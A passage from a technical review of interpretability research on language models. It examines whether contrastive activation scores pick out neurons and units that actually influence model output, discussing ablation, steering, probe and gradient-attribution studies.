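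The result for phrases is narrower than it looks. The intervention came just before the output layer, so earlier layers may already have used the information. BERT could also see the word it had to identify. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5.

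Later work found that the method removed too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. An alternative that removes only one direction per class worked better. That direction is the difference between the average vector for the class and the average for the rest. For broad parts of speech, removing these 12 directions lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while removing 12 random ones lowered it by less than 0.1 points.

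This gives some support to contrastive scores, since each direction is a difference in means. But each direction spans all dimensions, so the result doesn't show which individual dimensions matter. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because they lacked the data. However, a method that removes too much should exaggerate the damage, so this flaw is unlikely to explain why removing phrase boundaries caused no damage.

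### Can other components make up for the loss?

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70% of the original effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same phenomenon for individual attention heads on ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

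Sometimes the compensation is nearly complete. Three attention heads in GPT-2 Small help the model continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

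Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. S and T at least separate the examples, but a separation score can miss a dormant backup.

Components that are already active in the intact model can also compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge whether statements are true. In each model they weakened and then reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict, and measured the effect on 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Most of these were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons in the intact model and oppose them less when the signal weakens. One counterweight in Gemma contributed -2.1 to the preference for the correct verdict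 in the intact model, and up to +3.9 once the main signal was reversed.

In the formula above, $g_i\delta_i$ can be negative, so a component may separate true from false statements sharply while pushing the model toward the wrong answer. The separation score alone does not distinguish such a counterweight from a component that supports the right answer.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

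"Influence" covers several properties, and different uses of a ranking need different ones. A component is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails without it. It is sufficient if giving it the value it has on a positive example produces the behavior on a negative example. It is specific if changing it affects this behavior and little else.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. If the output requires both A and B, removing either breaks the behavior, but restoring only one has no effect, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If either A or B is enough, as with S and T, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. What researchers find therefore depends on whether they remove or restore components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a search that restores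 components one at a time finds at most part of an "and" gate.

Claiming that a model uses certain components for a task requires evidence that they are necessary, at least as a group. Claiming that they are the whole mechanism also requires evidence that they are sufficient. Components used for steering must be sufficient but don't have to be necessary. For example, raising S to 6 raises the output even though the model can do without S. Steering must also be specific enough to leave the rest of the text intact.

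Pruning requires evidence that the removed components can all be taken out together without harming anything the model should still do. A low separation score doesn't show this, because R scores zero even though it is needed. Ablating components one at a time doesn't show it either, because S and T each look dispensable.

Researchers must also measure other behaviors to tell whether an effect is specific. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, replaced the activations of the neurons most important for one task and tested the models on others. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. They had ranked the neurons by activation difference times gradient, so the result does not validate ranking by activation difference alone.

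### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers argued about separation and influence in image classifiers before they did so in today's language models. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. They then ablated the units one by one and measured the loss over all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was -0.428. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. A measure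 that also credits units with information about several classes gave similar results.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage to individual classes matters more than the total damage. In a network that recognizes 365 kinds of places, ablating a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A simple classifier used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class ablating the unit would damage most. It predicted correctly in 38% of cases, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

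The findings are compatible. Morcos and colleagues showed that selective units are not especially important to the network as a whole, while Zhou and colleagues showed that they can be important for particular classes. The second result is more relevant to users of contrastive scores, because their contrast concerns one property.

Two years later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units. They added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity. Penalizing it improved accuracy by more than 2 points on one dataset, and on CIFAR-10 they could reduce selectivity about 20-fold while losing about 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding it reduced accuracy in every network they tested. A network can therefore learn the task with hardly any selectivity, but ordinary networks may still use their selective units. *On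 the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data.

### Why a separation score may still find influential components

A case like P, with a large difference and no influence, may be rare after training. A neuron with a large difference and sizable output weights changes the residual stream, which every later layer reads. It has no effect only if its contribution lies in directions that none of those layers use, or if they cancel it. Training also often penalizes large weights, which tends to shrink those that don't help. But little in training would remove a harmless difference, and even the BERT model with random weights in the "dead salmon" test had activations that separated positive from negative reviews.

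The study of true and false statements offers more direct evidence. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the one or two main neurons in each model because these neurons separated true from false statements most sharply. The same neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict, so the strongest separation led to the most influential neurons in these four models on this task. Antverg and Belinkov likewise found that their difference in means tended to select neurons that the model uses, even though models can encode information they don't use.

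The score also doesn't have to rank components perfectly if researchers test the top candidates afterwards. If the logarithms of the differences and of the sensitivities are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the top 1% of components by score would contain only about 27% of the top 1% by influence. The top 10% by score would contain about 79% of those most influential components, and testing them all would take a tenth of the interventions needed to test every component. The longer list would still miss components like R, which matter equally on both sets of examples.

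## What happens when the top-ranked components are disabled or changed?

Researchers have disabled top-ranked components in dozens of language models, with conflicting results. Disabling the components that respond more to sentences than to nonwords clearly impairs the models. Disabling components chosen for particular grammar rules also does damage in most of the models tested, but disabling those chosen for social reasoning or arithmetic often does little more damage than disabling a control set. Most of these experiments zero dimensions of the residual stream (called units) rather than MLP neurons.

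### Language and grammar

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran their language localizer on ten models with up to 13 billion parameters and zeroed the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with strings of nonwords. They measured the damage on three benchmarks: SyntaxGym and BLiMP for grammar, and GLUE for broader tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. As a control, they zeroed equally many units drawn at random from the rest of the model, three times per model. Removing the top 0.125% of units, which is only 163 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered performance with Cohen's *d* of 0.8. Removing random units gave a *d* of 0.1. (Cohen's *d* here describes the drop in performance, not the separation between activations.)

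Removing the top-ranked 1% of units left the models unable to write coherent text. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact Mistral-7B continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", but the model without those units repeated the word "fool". When a random 1% of units was removed instead, Mistral-7B still produced the usual ending.

These units clearly matter, but the experiment can't show that they matter only for language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic or reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a language model can't show the same pattern, because every task is given to it as text, and a model that can't process sentences fails them all. Within GLUE, performance fell far more on judgments of grammar and sentiment than on two tests of inference. Inference may rely partly on other units, but a task on which the intact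 model barely beats chance also has little accuracy to lose.

For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using 500 sentence pairs, then disabled those units and tested the model on the other 500. Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1%. The drop was also larger than for random units when they zeroed 0.5% or 5% of the units, and when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

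The drop varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but by only 3.9 to 5.5 points in four other models and by 0.76 in DeepSeek-7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be 3.9 points. Removing DeepSeek's selected units reduced its accuracy by less than removing random units did on average across the seven models, so there is no good evidence that its selected units matter for grammar.

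Gemma's large drop may be partly due to a single unit, which ranked in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena. If this unit is one of the outlier dimensions that a model can't work without, zeroing it would lower accuracy on almost any task. The random control probably wouldn't reveal this, because each random draw of 1% of the units had only a 1% chance of including it, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues made four draws. Zeroing only that unit and testing the model on ordinary text would show whether the model depends on it in general.

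There was no significant relationship between how repeatable a phenomenon's units were and how much ablation affected it. The units found in the two halves of the data overlapped fairly highly for every phenomenon, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Even so, high overlap can't replace an ablation test.

### Social reasoning and arithmetic

The evidence is weaker for more specialized abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted two other localizers from neuroscience. For the first, they contrasted ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign, to look for units involved in theory of mind. For the second, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, to look for a counterpart to the brain's multiple-demand network, a set of regions that become more active as a task gets harder.

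One paper zeroed the top 1% of units in ten instruction-tuned models. In three models, removing the arithmetic units did more damage on difficult math problems than removing random units. In four, removing the theory-of-mind units did more damage on false-belief questions. The paper reports both effects as statistically significant, but it appears to have grouped the models by whether they showed the effect before testing for significance. Grouping them this way would nearly always produce a significant result.

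Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. For theory of mind, they again used ten stories on each side of the contrast. For arithmetic, they used 100 hard problems with numbers from 100 to 200 and 100 easy ones with numbers from 1 to 20. They compared the top 1% of units with 15 random sets and with the "bottom" 1%.

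Zeroing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing the controls on three sets of false-belief questions or on three benchmarks of mathematical and visual reasoning. On one of the benchmarks, a set of 4,914 math problems, zeroing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than zeroing the top units or the random ones.

The bottom-ranked units are not a neutral control, although the paper describes them as the least involved in the task. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by signed Welch's *t*, so a unit with the same average activation in both conditions gets a *t* of 0 and falls in the middle of the ranking. The units at the bottom have the most negative *t*, which means their activations are much higher on the control stimuli. For the arithmetic localizer, these units are more active on easy arithmetic than on hard arithmetic, and there is no reason to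 expect a model to solve math problems well without them.

Whether a unit ranks at the top or the bottom is largely a matter of convention, because in a model with RMSNorm one can reverse the sign of a residual dimension without changing the outputs. A unit that averages 3 on hard problems and 1 on easy ones would then average -3 and -1, which would move it from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Both ends of the ranking contain units that separate the two conditions, so a neutral control would use units with a *t* near zero.

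The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, and the top units did no significantly greater damage there either. But the arithmetic contrast was poorly suited to finding units needed for mathematics. Both conditions require addition and subtraction, so a unit that the model uses for all arithmetic has similar activations in both and scores near zero, like component R in the earlier example. The contrast finds units that respond to difficulty or to larger numbers, and solving a geometry problem may not require either kind.

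Jamaa and colleagues also found that zeroing the arithmetic units did more damage on all three social benchmarks than zeroing the theory-of-mind units. They conclude that the method may be unable to tell the two abilities apart. But zeroing the arithmetic units might do more damage on every task, as in this invented example.

| Units zeroed | Points lost on social questions | Points lost on math questions |
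|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 6 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 9 | 12 |

Disabling the arithmetic units lowers social reasoning performance by 9 points, compared with 6 for the theory-of-mind units. But disabling each set hurts its own task most, so both localizers have worked. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Testing for it requires measuring the effect of each set on both tasks, and the cross-task analysis leaves out the effect of the theory-of-mind units on math.

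Tsvilodub and colleagues obtained more positive results with far more stimuli. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 examples, 100 for each condition, modeled on material from brain-imaging studies. They ran eight versions of the theory-of-mind localizer on 20 models. Each version selected at most 1% of the units, all with a statistically significant difference. They also used a better control, which was an equal number of units with the smallest absolute scores among those without a significant difference.

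They tested each damaged model on 19 to 24 datasets about theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Averaged over all models and localizers, zeroing the selected units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35) and by 0.30 on pragmatics. These are regression coefficients. On the log-odds scale, the default for this kind of regression, a drop of 0.25 would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 54%.

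The difference from the control matters more, and it was only 0.06 for theory of mind (0.02 to 0.11) and 0.07 for pragmatics (0.02 to 0.12). Zeroing the control units must therefore have lowered theory-of-mind performance by about 0.19, three quarters as much as zeroing the selected units. At 60% accuracy, the extra loss from choosing units by contrast score is about 1.5 percentage points.

The advantage over the control also appeared for only three of the eight localizers, two based on stories about beliefs and desires and one on economic games. The localizer for communicative intentions should be the most relevant to pragmatics, but it did not show the advantage, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

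It is also unclear how specific the damage was. The estimated drop on two tests of general language ability was 0.13, which was not credibly above zero, but the interval was wide (-0.10 to 0.35). The effect on pragmatics was not credibly larger than the effect on general language. In selected models, zeroing the units lowered performance on entity tracking (following which objects are where) about as much as on theory of mind. Many false-belief stories involve an object that someone has moved, so some of these units may track objects rather than beliefs.

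### Damaging a model to imitate aphasia

In one experiment, damaging random units worked as well as damaging selected ones, though the test was not very sensitive. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes text and images, and compared its mistakes with those of 278 people who had language impairments after a stroke. The patients and the model named the same pictures. Each answer fell into one of seven categories, such as correct, a related word ("moth" for "butterfly") or an invented word ("flitterfly").

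Yang and colleagues multiplied the weights connected to units by random factors instead of zeroing the units, which reversed the sign of 18% to 31% of the affected weights. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and noise strength, and looked for the one that best reproduced each patient's mistakes. The model matched 59.4% of patients in at least six of the seven categories when they damaged random units, and 58.3% when they damaged units that a localizer had selected.

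This tie is weak evidence for two reasons. The tests damaged between 10% and 100% of a layer's units, and large random samples include many of the selected units: half of them on average at 50%, and all of them at 100%. The localizer also compared the response to each picture with the response to the others, without a condition in which the model named nothing. It therefore tended to select units that distinguish between pictures, which are not necessarily the ones needed for finding words.

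The outcome was not task performance but similarity to a patient, so two kinds of damage could differ in severity and still match equally well. (The figure for random units is also uncertain. The supplement says that both percentages come from the same 20 random seeds, but a table in the same supplement gives what appears to be the same measure as 62.9% for 20 seeds and 59.4% for 50.)

### Raising activations instead of removing them

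Zeroing a component tests whether the model can do without it. Other researchers have set components to the values they usually take when a concept is present, to see whether the concept then appears in the model's output.

Suau and colleagues ranked units in two GPT-2 models by average precision and fixed the top ones at their average value on positive examples while the model wrote. When the concept was "bird" and the text opened with "Once upon a time", the text gradually moved toward the concept as they fixed more units. With 60 units fixed, the model wrote about an invasion of house sparrows. With 200, it repeated the word "bird", so fixing too many units damages the text even when the concept is clearly present.

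They also measured the effect on gender bias, using 1,037 sentence openings that mention an occupation, such as "The nurse said that". For each opening, they counted how many units they had to set to a fixed value before GPT-2 Medium was equally likely to continue with "she" or "he". The median was about 15 units for the concept "woman" and 4 for "man". Openings with a stronger initial bias needed more units. When the two pronouns were equally likely, the text had a median perplexity of 65 to 70, compared with 83 to 85 for FUDGE, a method that uses an extra trained network to adjust the output.

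To check the ranking, Suau and colleagues held the top 30 units at fixed values, then the next 30, and so on, and compared the results with those from ten random sets of 30. Fixing the top 30 raised the probability of the intended pronoun most. The effect generally declined further down the ranking, although it rose again for one group between ranks 91 and 150 in each test. This supports the ranking, but the test covered only two sentence openings. The comparison with random units is also somewhat uneven, because a unit that doesn't respond to the concept has about the same average with and without it, so fixing it at that average changes less.

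Suau and colleagues report that expert units are useful for inducing a concept, but zeroing them did not remove it. Antverg and Belinkov similarly found that shifting activations worked where zeroing failed. One possible reason is redundancy. As with component S in the earlier example, increasing an expert unit's activation may raise the output even though the model does not need that unit.

A second possible reason is that a unit can output zero when the concept is present. Suau and colleagues recorded the outputs of linear layers, which can be negative. Suppose a unit averages -2 on ordinary text and 0 on text about birds, and separates the two perfectly. Setting it to zero would give it the value it has when the text is about birds. Suppressing the concept would require setting it to -2.

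*Psychological Concept Neurons* raises and lowers activations in the same experiment. Llama-3-8B was given 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and had to name which of five traits, such as extraversion, each one described. For each trait, the researchers ranked the model's MLP neurons by average precision and took the top 30%. They set the neurons for a target trait to their 99th percentile on statements about that trait, and the neurons for the correct trait to their 1st percentile on other statements.

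One of two tests of the effect used a probe trained to read the trait from the activations at layer 16. Intervening on neurons in that layer switched the probe's answer to the target trait in up to about 80% of cases. Raising only the activations of the target trait's neurons also moved answers toward the target, with few switches to other traits. Lowering the activations of the correct trait's neurons mostly spread the answers over the remaining traits.

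The second measure was the trait the model itself named. Changing the top 30% of neurons chosen from the whole model, about 138,000 neurons, switched the answer to the target trait in at most about half of cases. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead, and the effects for conscientiousness and open-mindedness were small. Changing neurons in layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the model's answers.

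The gap between the two measures illustrates the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses. The probe reads the activations that the intervention has just changed, so its answer is likely to switch whether or not the rest of the model uses those neurons. The effect on the model's own answers is better evidence of influence, but the paper doesn't compare the selected neurons with a random set, and forcing nearly a third of a model's neurons to extreme values could change its answers for many reasons. The researchers also used the same 60 statements to select the neurons and to test them.

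In some cases, removing components seems to strengthen the property they were chosen for. Enkhbayar zeroed neurons in GPT-2 Medium that separate Melville's prose from AI-written imitations, then scored the style of the text the model produced. The table shows the results for neurons in layer 21.

| Neurons zeroed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | -13.4% |
| 2 | No change |
| 5 | -8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
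| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

Removing 50 neurons raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar suggests that neurons that respond to literary text may interfere with writing it. The counterweights described earlier show that this is possible.

But the data are too thin to support the claim. The model generated 250 tokens for each of only three prompts, with some randomness in the sampling. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13%, while removing two left it unchanged, so much of the variation may be noise. Removing neurons from four layers together lowered the score by 20.7%, but the paper doesn't seem to compare these results with the effect of removing random neurons. The neuron with the largest individual effect, in layer 18, is also missing from the paper's list of the 20 most discriminating neurons, although the text lists it among the top ten.

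The paper's other interventions suggest the opposite. When Enkhbayar multiplied the activations of the top 20 Melville-preferring neurons in each layer by 2.5, the average word length fell from 5.24 to 4.62 letters and the density of commas rose from 3.8 to 5.2. Both changes move the text toward Melville's style, so it would be surprising if removing the neurons did too.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that neurons found through contrastive search affect whether instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests.

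### Why do the results disagree?

The ablation studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate one cause.

| Study | Examples on each side | Control units | Damage: selected / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | 240 | Random | *d* of 0.8 / 0.1 |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues, grammar | 500 | Random | 7.6 / 1.7 points |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues, theory of mind | 100 per condition | Smallest absolute score | 0.25 / about 0.19 in log-odds |
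| Jamaa and colleagues, theory of mind | 10 | Random; most negative *t* | No significant difference |
| Jamaa and colleagues, arithmetic | 100 | Random; most negative *t* | Top units no worse than controls |

The contrast between sentences and nonwords is the broadest, and it produced the clearest damage. Sentences differ from nonwords in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so the localizer can pick up units involved in any of these, and almost every later computation depends on them. A story about a false belief and a story about an outdated map require mostly the same processing. Units that the model needs for both stories cancel out in the contrast, and the remaining units may contribute only a small part of the answer. A broader contrast therefore makes damage easier to detect, but it also makes it harder to tell what the damaged units did.

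Ten stories on each side are too few to identify individual units reliably. If activations are normally distributed, a unit with no real difference has a 1% chance of a *t* above 2.55. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,300 would exceed this value by chance, enough to fill the top 1%. A unit with a large true difference (a Cohen's *d* of 1) would exceed it only about 40% of the time. With 100 stories on each side, such a unit would almost always exceed the corresponding threshold.

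This could explain part of the difference between the two theory-of-mind studies. But the arithmetic localizer failed even with 100 problems on each side of the contrast, and five of the eight localizers that Tsvilodub and colleagues built from their larger dataset did not beat the control. More examples make the ranking more precise without making the contrast match the ability any better.

Random units are a weak control when the selected units differ from typical ones in ways unrelated to the contrast, such as which layers they are in. When Yang and colleagues damaged only the first layer of their model, it named 20% of the pictures correctly on average, compared with 72% when they damaged only the last. If a localizer favors layers where any damage has severe effects, its units will look more important than random units from the whole model. The language and grammar studies drew their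 random units from the whole model, so part of the effect they found could come from the layers rather than the units. Drawing random units from the same layers as the selected units, in the same proportions, would remove this problem.

The selected units may also have unusually large activations, and zeroing a large activation is a bigger change. A control set of units with near-zero scores corrects for this no better than a random set, unless its units have activations of similar size. A near-zero set may also include units like component R, which the model needs for every question in the benchmark. That could be why zeroing the control units did so much damage in the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues. Reporting a random set as well would help show whether zeroing the selected units does unusually little damage or zeroing the near-zero set does unusually much.

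**Type of component.** Zeroing a residual dimension erases everything that earlier heads and neurons have written there. Removing 1% of the units from Mistral-7B affects about 41 dimensions after each block, and each may carry many unrelated signals. Jamaa and colleagues suggest looking at activations inside the blocks instead. Zhao and colleagues did this with MLP neurons in their experiments on cultures and emotions, and the damage was mostly confined to the target class. However, those experiments also compared classes within a single task, so the design, rather than the choice of component, may explain why the damage was more contained.

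Disabling units can cause general damage, and a model that has trouble reading its instructions gets social questions wrong too. The scoring method may make this worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer, which works even if the damaged model can no longer write properly. Jamaa and colleagues asked the model to produce the letter of the correct answer. A model that still favors the right answer but no longer follows the required format would fail their test, whichever units they had removed. These failures add errors to every condition and can hide a real difference between selected and control units.

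The grammar experiment by Kong and colleagues addressed general damage most directly, because its control harmed the prediction of ordinary text as much as the main intervention did. None of the localizer studies in the table used a control matched in this way. A theory-of-mind study could do so by zeroing the selected units and measuring the rise in perplexity on ordinary text, then zeroing control units from the same layers instead, adding more until perplexity rose equally. If zeroing the selected units still reduced accuracy more than zeroing the controls on false-belief questions, but not on entity tracking, general damage could not explain the difference.

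## How do these scores compare with trained probes and gradient attribution?

An ablation test can show that the components chosen by a contrastive score are more influential than randomly chosen ones, but another method might find better ones. The main alternatives are trained probes and gradient attribution. In 2021 Antverg and Belinkov compared Probeless, their difference-in-means ranking, with two probe-based rankings. They studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT.

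### Predicting a label versus changing the output

One of the two rankings, Linear, sorts neurons by the size of their weights in a linear classifier. The other, Gaussian, fits a normal distribution to the activations for each label, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the predictions. Antverg and Belinkov compared the three rankings on 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

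Researchers had usually judged such a ranking by training a probe on only the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They tested the Gaussian and Linear probes with every ranking, with each ranking reversed, and with a random ranking. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with neurons from a reversed ranking, supposedly the least informative, than the Linear probe did with the top neurons from its own ranking. The Probeless ranking predicted labels reasonably well but usually trailed the other two rankings.

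They then changed the neurons and looked at the model's output. To turn a masculine noun feminine, for example, they shifted each selected neuron toward its feminine average:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,[q_i(z') - q_i(z)].$$

Here $q_i(z)$ is neuron $i$'s average for the current value of the property, and $q_i(z')$ is its average for the target value. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. A change counted as a success if the model produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". The table lists the success rate once changing more neurons stopped raising it, followed by the number of neurons changed.

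| Property | Layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39%, 60 | 26%, 150 | 38%, 30 |
| English tense | 7 | 37%, 50 | 34%, 70 | 34%, 30 |
| English tense | 12 | 51%, 60 | 41%, 120 | 46%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28%, 110 | 19%, 100 | 35%, 60 |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26%, 50 | 20%, 40 | 25%, 30 |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 | 40%, 80 |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29%, 50 | 25%, 80 | 37%, 50 |
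| Spanish gender | 7 | 29%, 50 | 31%, 50 | 33%, 30 |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26%, 130 | 16%, 110 | 35%, 60 |

Probeless had the highest success rate in five of the nine rows and Linear in the other four, but Probeless never needed more neurons than its competitors. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear and Probeless performed best.

The test favors Probeless, though, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. If one neuron's averages are 2 apart and another's are 0.2 apart, a coefficient of 8 moves the first by 16 and the second by 1.6. For a property with two values, no other ranking can move the same number of neurons by a larger total distance, because Probeless pairs the largest differences with the largest coefficients. A neuron with a small but perfectly reliable difference hardly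 moves, so the test can't show whether the model uses it. This helps explain why neurons from the bottom of the Probeless ranking had no effect.

A fairer test would rescale the shifts so that every ranking moved the activations equally far. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because a large shift in an arbitrary direction should garble the output rather than change one grammatical feature. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 neurons chosen by Probeless for Spanish gender in layer 2, 49% of the outputs were wrong, and about three quarters of these errors (37% of all outputs) were the right word with the wrong gender.

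Zeroing the same 50 neurons made only 1% of the outputs wrong and never changed the gender. In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. M-BERT's input included the word it had to produce, which may have made the task too easy for zeroing to matter. Zeroing also showed no clear difference between the rankings, so the case for Probeless depends on the shift.

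Besides redundancy, the size of the change could explain why shifting worked and zeroing didn't. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a single-block model that the effect of ablating a component depends on its own activation, while the effect of patching in another input's activation depends on the difference between the two activations. A small effect from one therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from the other. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.1 on masculine nouns and 0.9 on feminine ones. Zeroing it on a typical masculine noun changes the activation by 0.1, and patching in the feminine average changes it by 0.8. Shifting it by 8 times that difference changes it by 6.4, which is 64 times the change from zeroing.

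### Why a probe can rank an uninformative neuron highly

A probe's weights depend on all the neurons together, whereas a separation score is computed for each neuron separately. Suppose neuron 1's activation is a signal plus noise, where the signal is 1 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones, and neuron 2's activation is the same noise alone. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, Cohen's *d* is 0.5 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. But subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the signal exactly, so a linear probe gives them weights of 1 and -1 and ranks them equally by magnitude.

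Neuron 2 helps the probe predict the label, even though it does not respond to the property. It belongs in the ranking only if a later layer makes the same subtraction. In that case, the model needs neuron 2 and the separation score misses it. Otherwise, the probe combines the activations in a way that the model doesn't.

The same issue affects steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues that tried to make a model more truthful by changing the outputs of selected attention heads. Steering with the difference between the two classes' mean activations worked much better than steering with the weights of a logistic regression probe. In the two-neuron example, the difference in means changes only neuron 1, as a real change in the property would.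 The probe weights also lower neuron 2, which would be unusual in the model's normal activations. The experiment supports using the difference in means over probe weights, but only for whole directions, not for choosing individual components.

### Does agreement between methods help?

Fan and colleagues tried to avoid using probe accuracy to test rankings. They found that a linear classifier using 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% using neurons selected by four interpretation methods. When random neurons do this well, probe accuracy is of little use for distinguishing good rankings from bad ones.

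One evaluation compared the methods by voting, on the hypothesis that neurons selected by several methods are more informative. Six methods ranked the neurons, and each neuron received points for its position on each list. The neurons with the most points formed a consensus list, and a method's score was its overlap with that list. Probeless scored highest at 0.53. Three linear classifiers that differ only in how they penalize large weights scored 0.51, 0.47 and 0.36. Intersection over union scored 0.37, the Gaussian method 0.17 and a random selection 0.02.

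Probeless may therefore be a good substitute for training several probes and combining their lists. But the vote doesn't show that the neurons influence the output, because all six methods measure how activations relate to labels, and none measures what changing a neuron does to the output. The question-mark neuron from the earlier example, which separates harmful from harmless prompts only because of their punctuation, could rank high under all six methods. The three linear classifiers are also similar to one another, so their rankings aren't independent.

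### How gradient attribution works

Attribution patching estimates, for every component at once, what activation patching would measure one component at a time. Han and colleagues explain it with the sentences "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which require "are" and "is". The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations. A backward pass from the model's preference for the correct verb then gives the gradient at each neuron. The score is

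$$(v_i - v_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_i},$$

where $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are neuron $i$'s activations on the original and the altered sentence and $m$ is the preference. This is the product of difference and sensitivity, $g_i\delta_i$, discussed earlier, so a neuron that detects plural nouns scores zero if the choice of verb isn't sensitive to it. The estimate takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) notes.

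A gradient at a single point can mislead when the output doesn't respond linearly. Suppose the preference rises by 3 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 4 on the original sentence and 0 on the altered one, so the neuron's true effect is 3. The gradient at 4 is zero, so attribution patching gives the neuron a score of zero.

Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations:

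$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (v_i - v_i')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_i}\right|_{v_i' + \frac{j}{n}(v_i - v_i')}.$$

With ten steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. The gradient is 3 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.6 and the score is 2.4. More steps would bring the score closer to 3, but each step needs its own backward pass.

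RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, an older technique that distributes the output among the components layer by layer. The forward pass stays the same, but RelP makes four changes to the backward pass:

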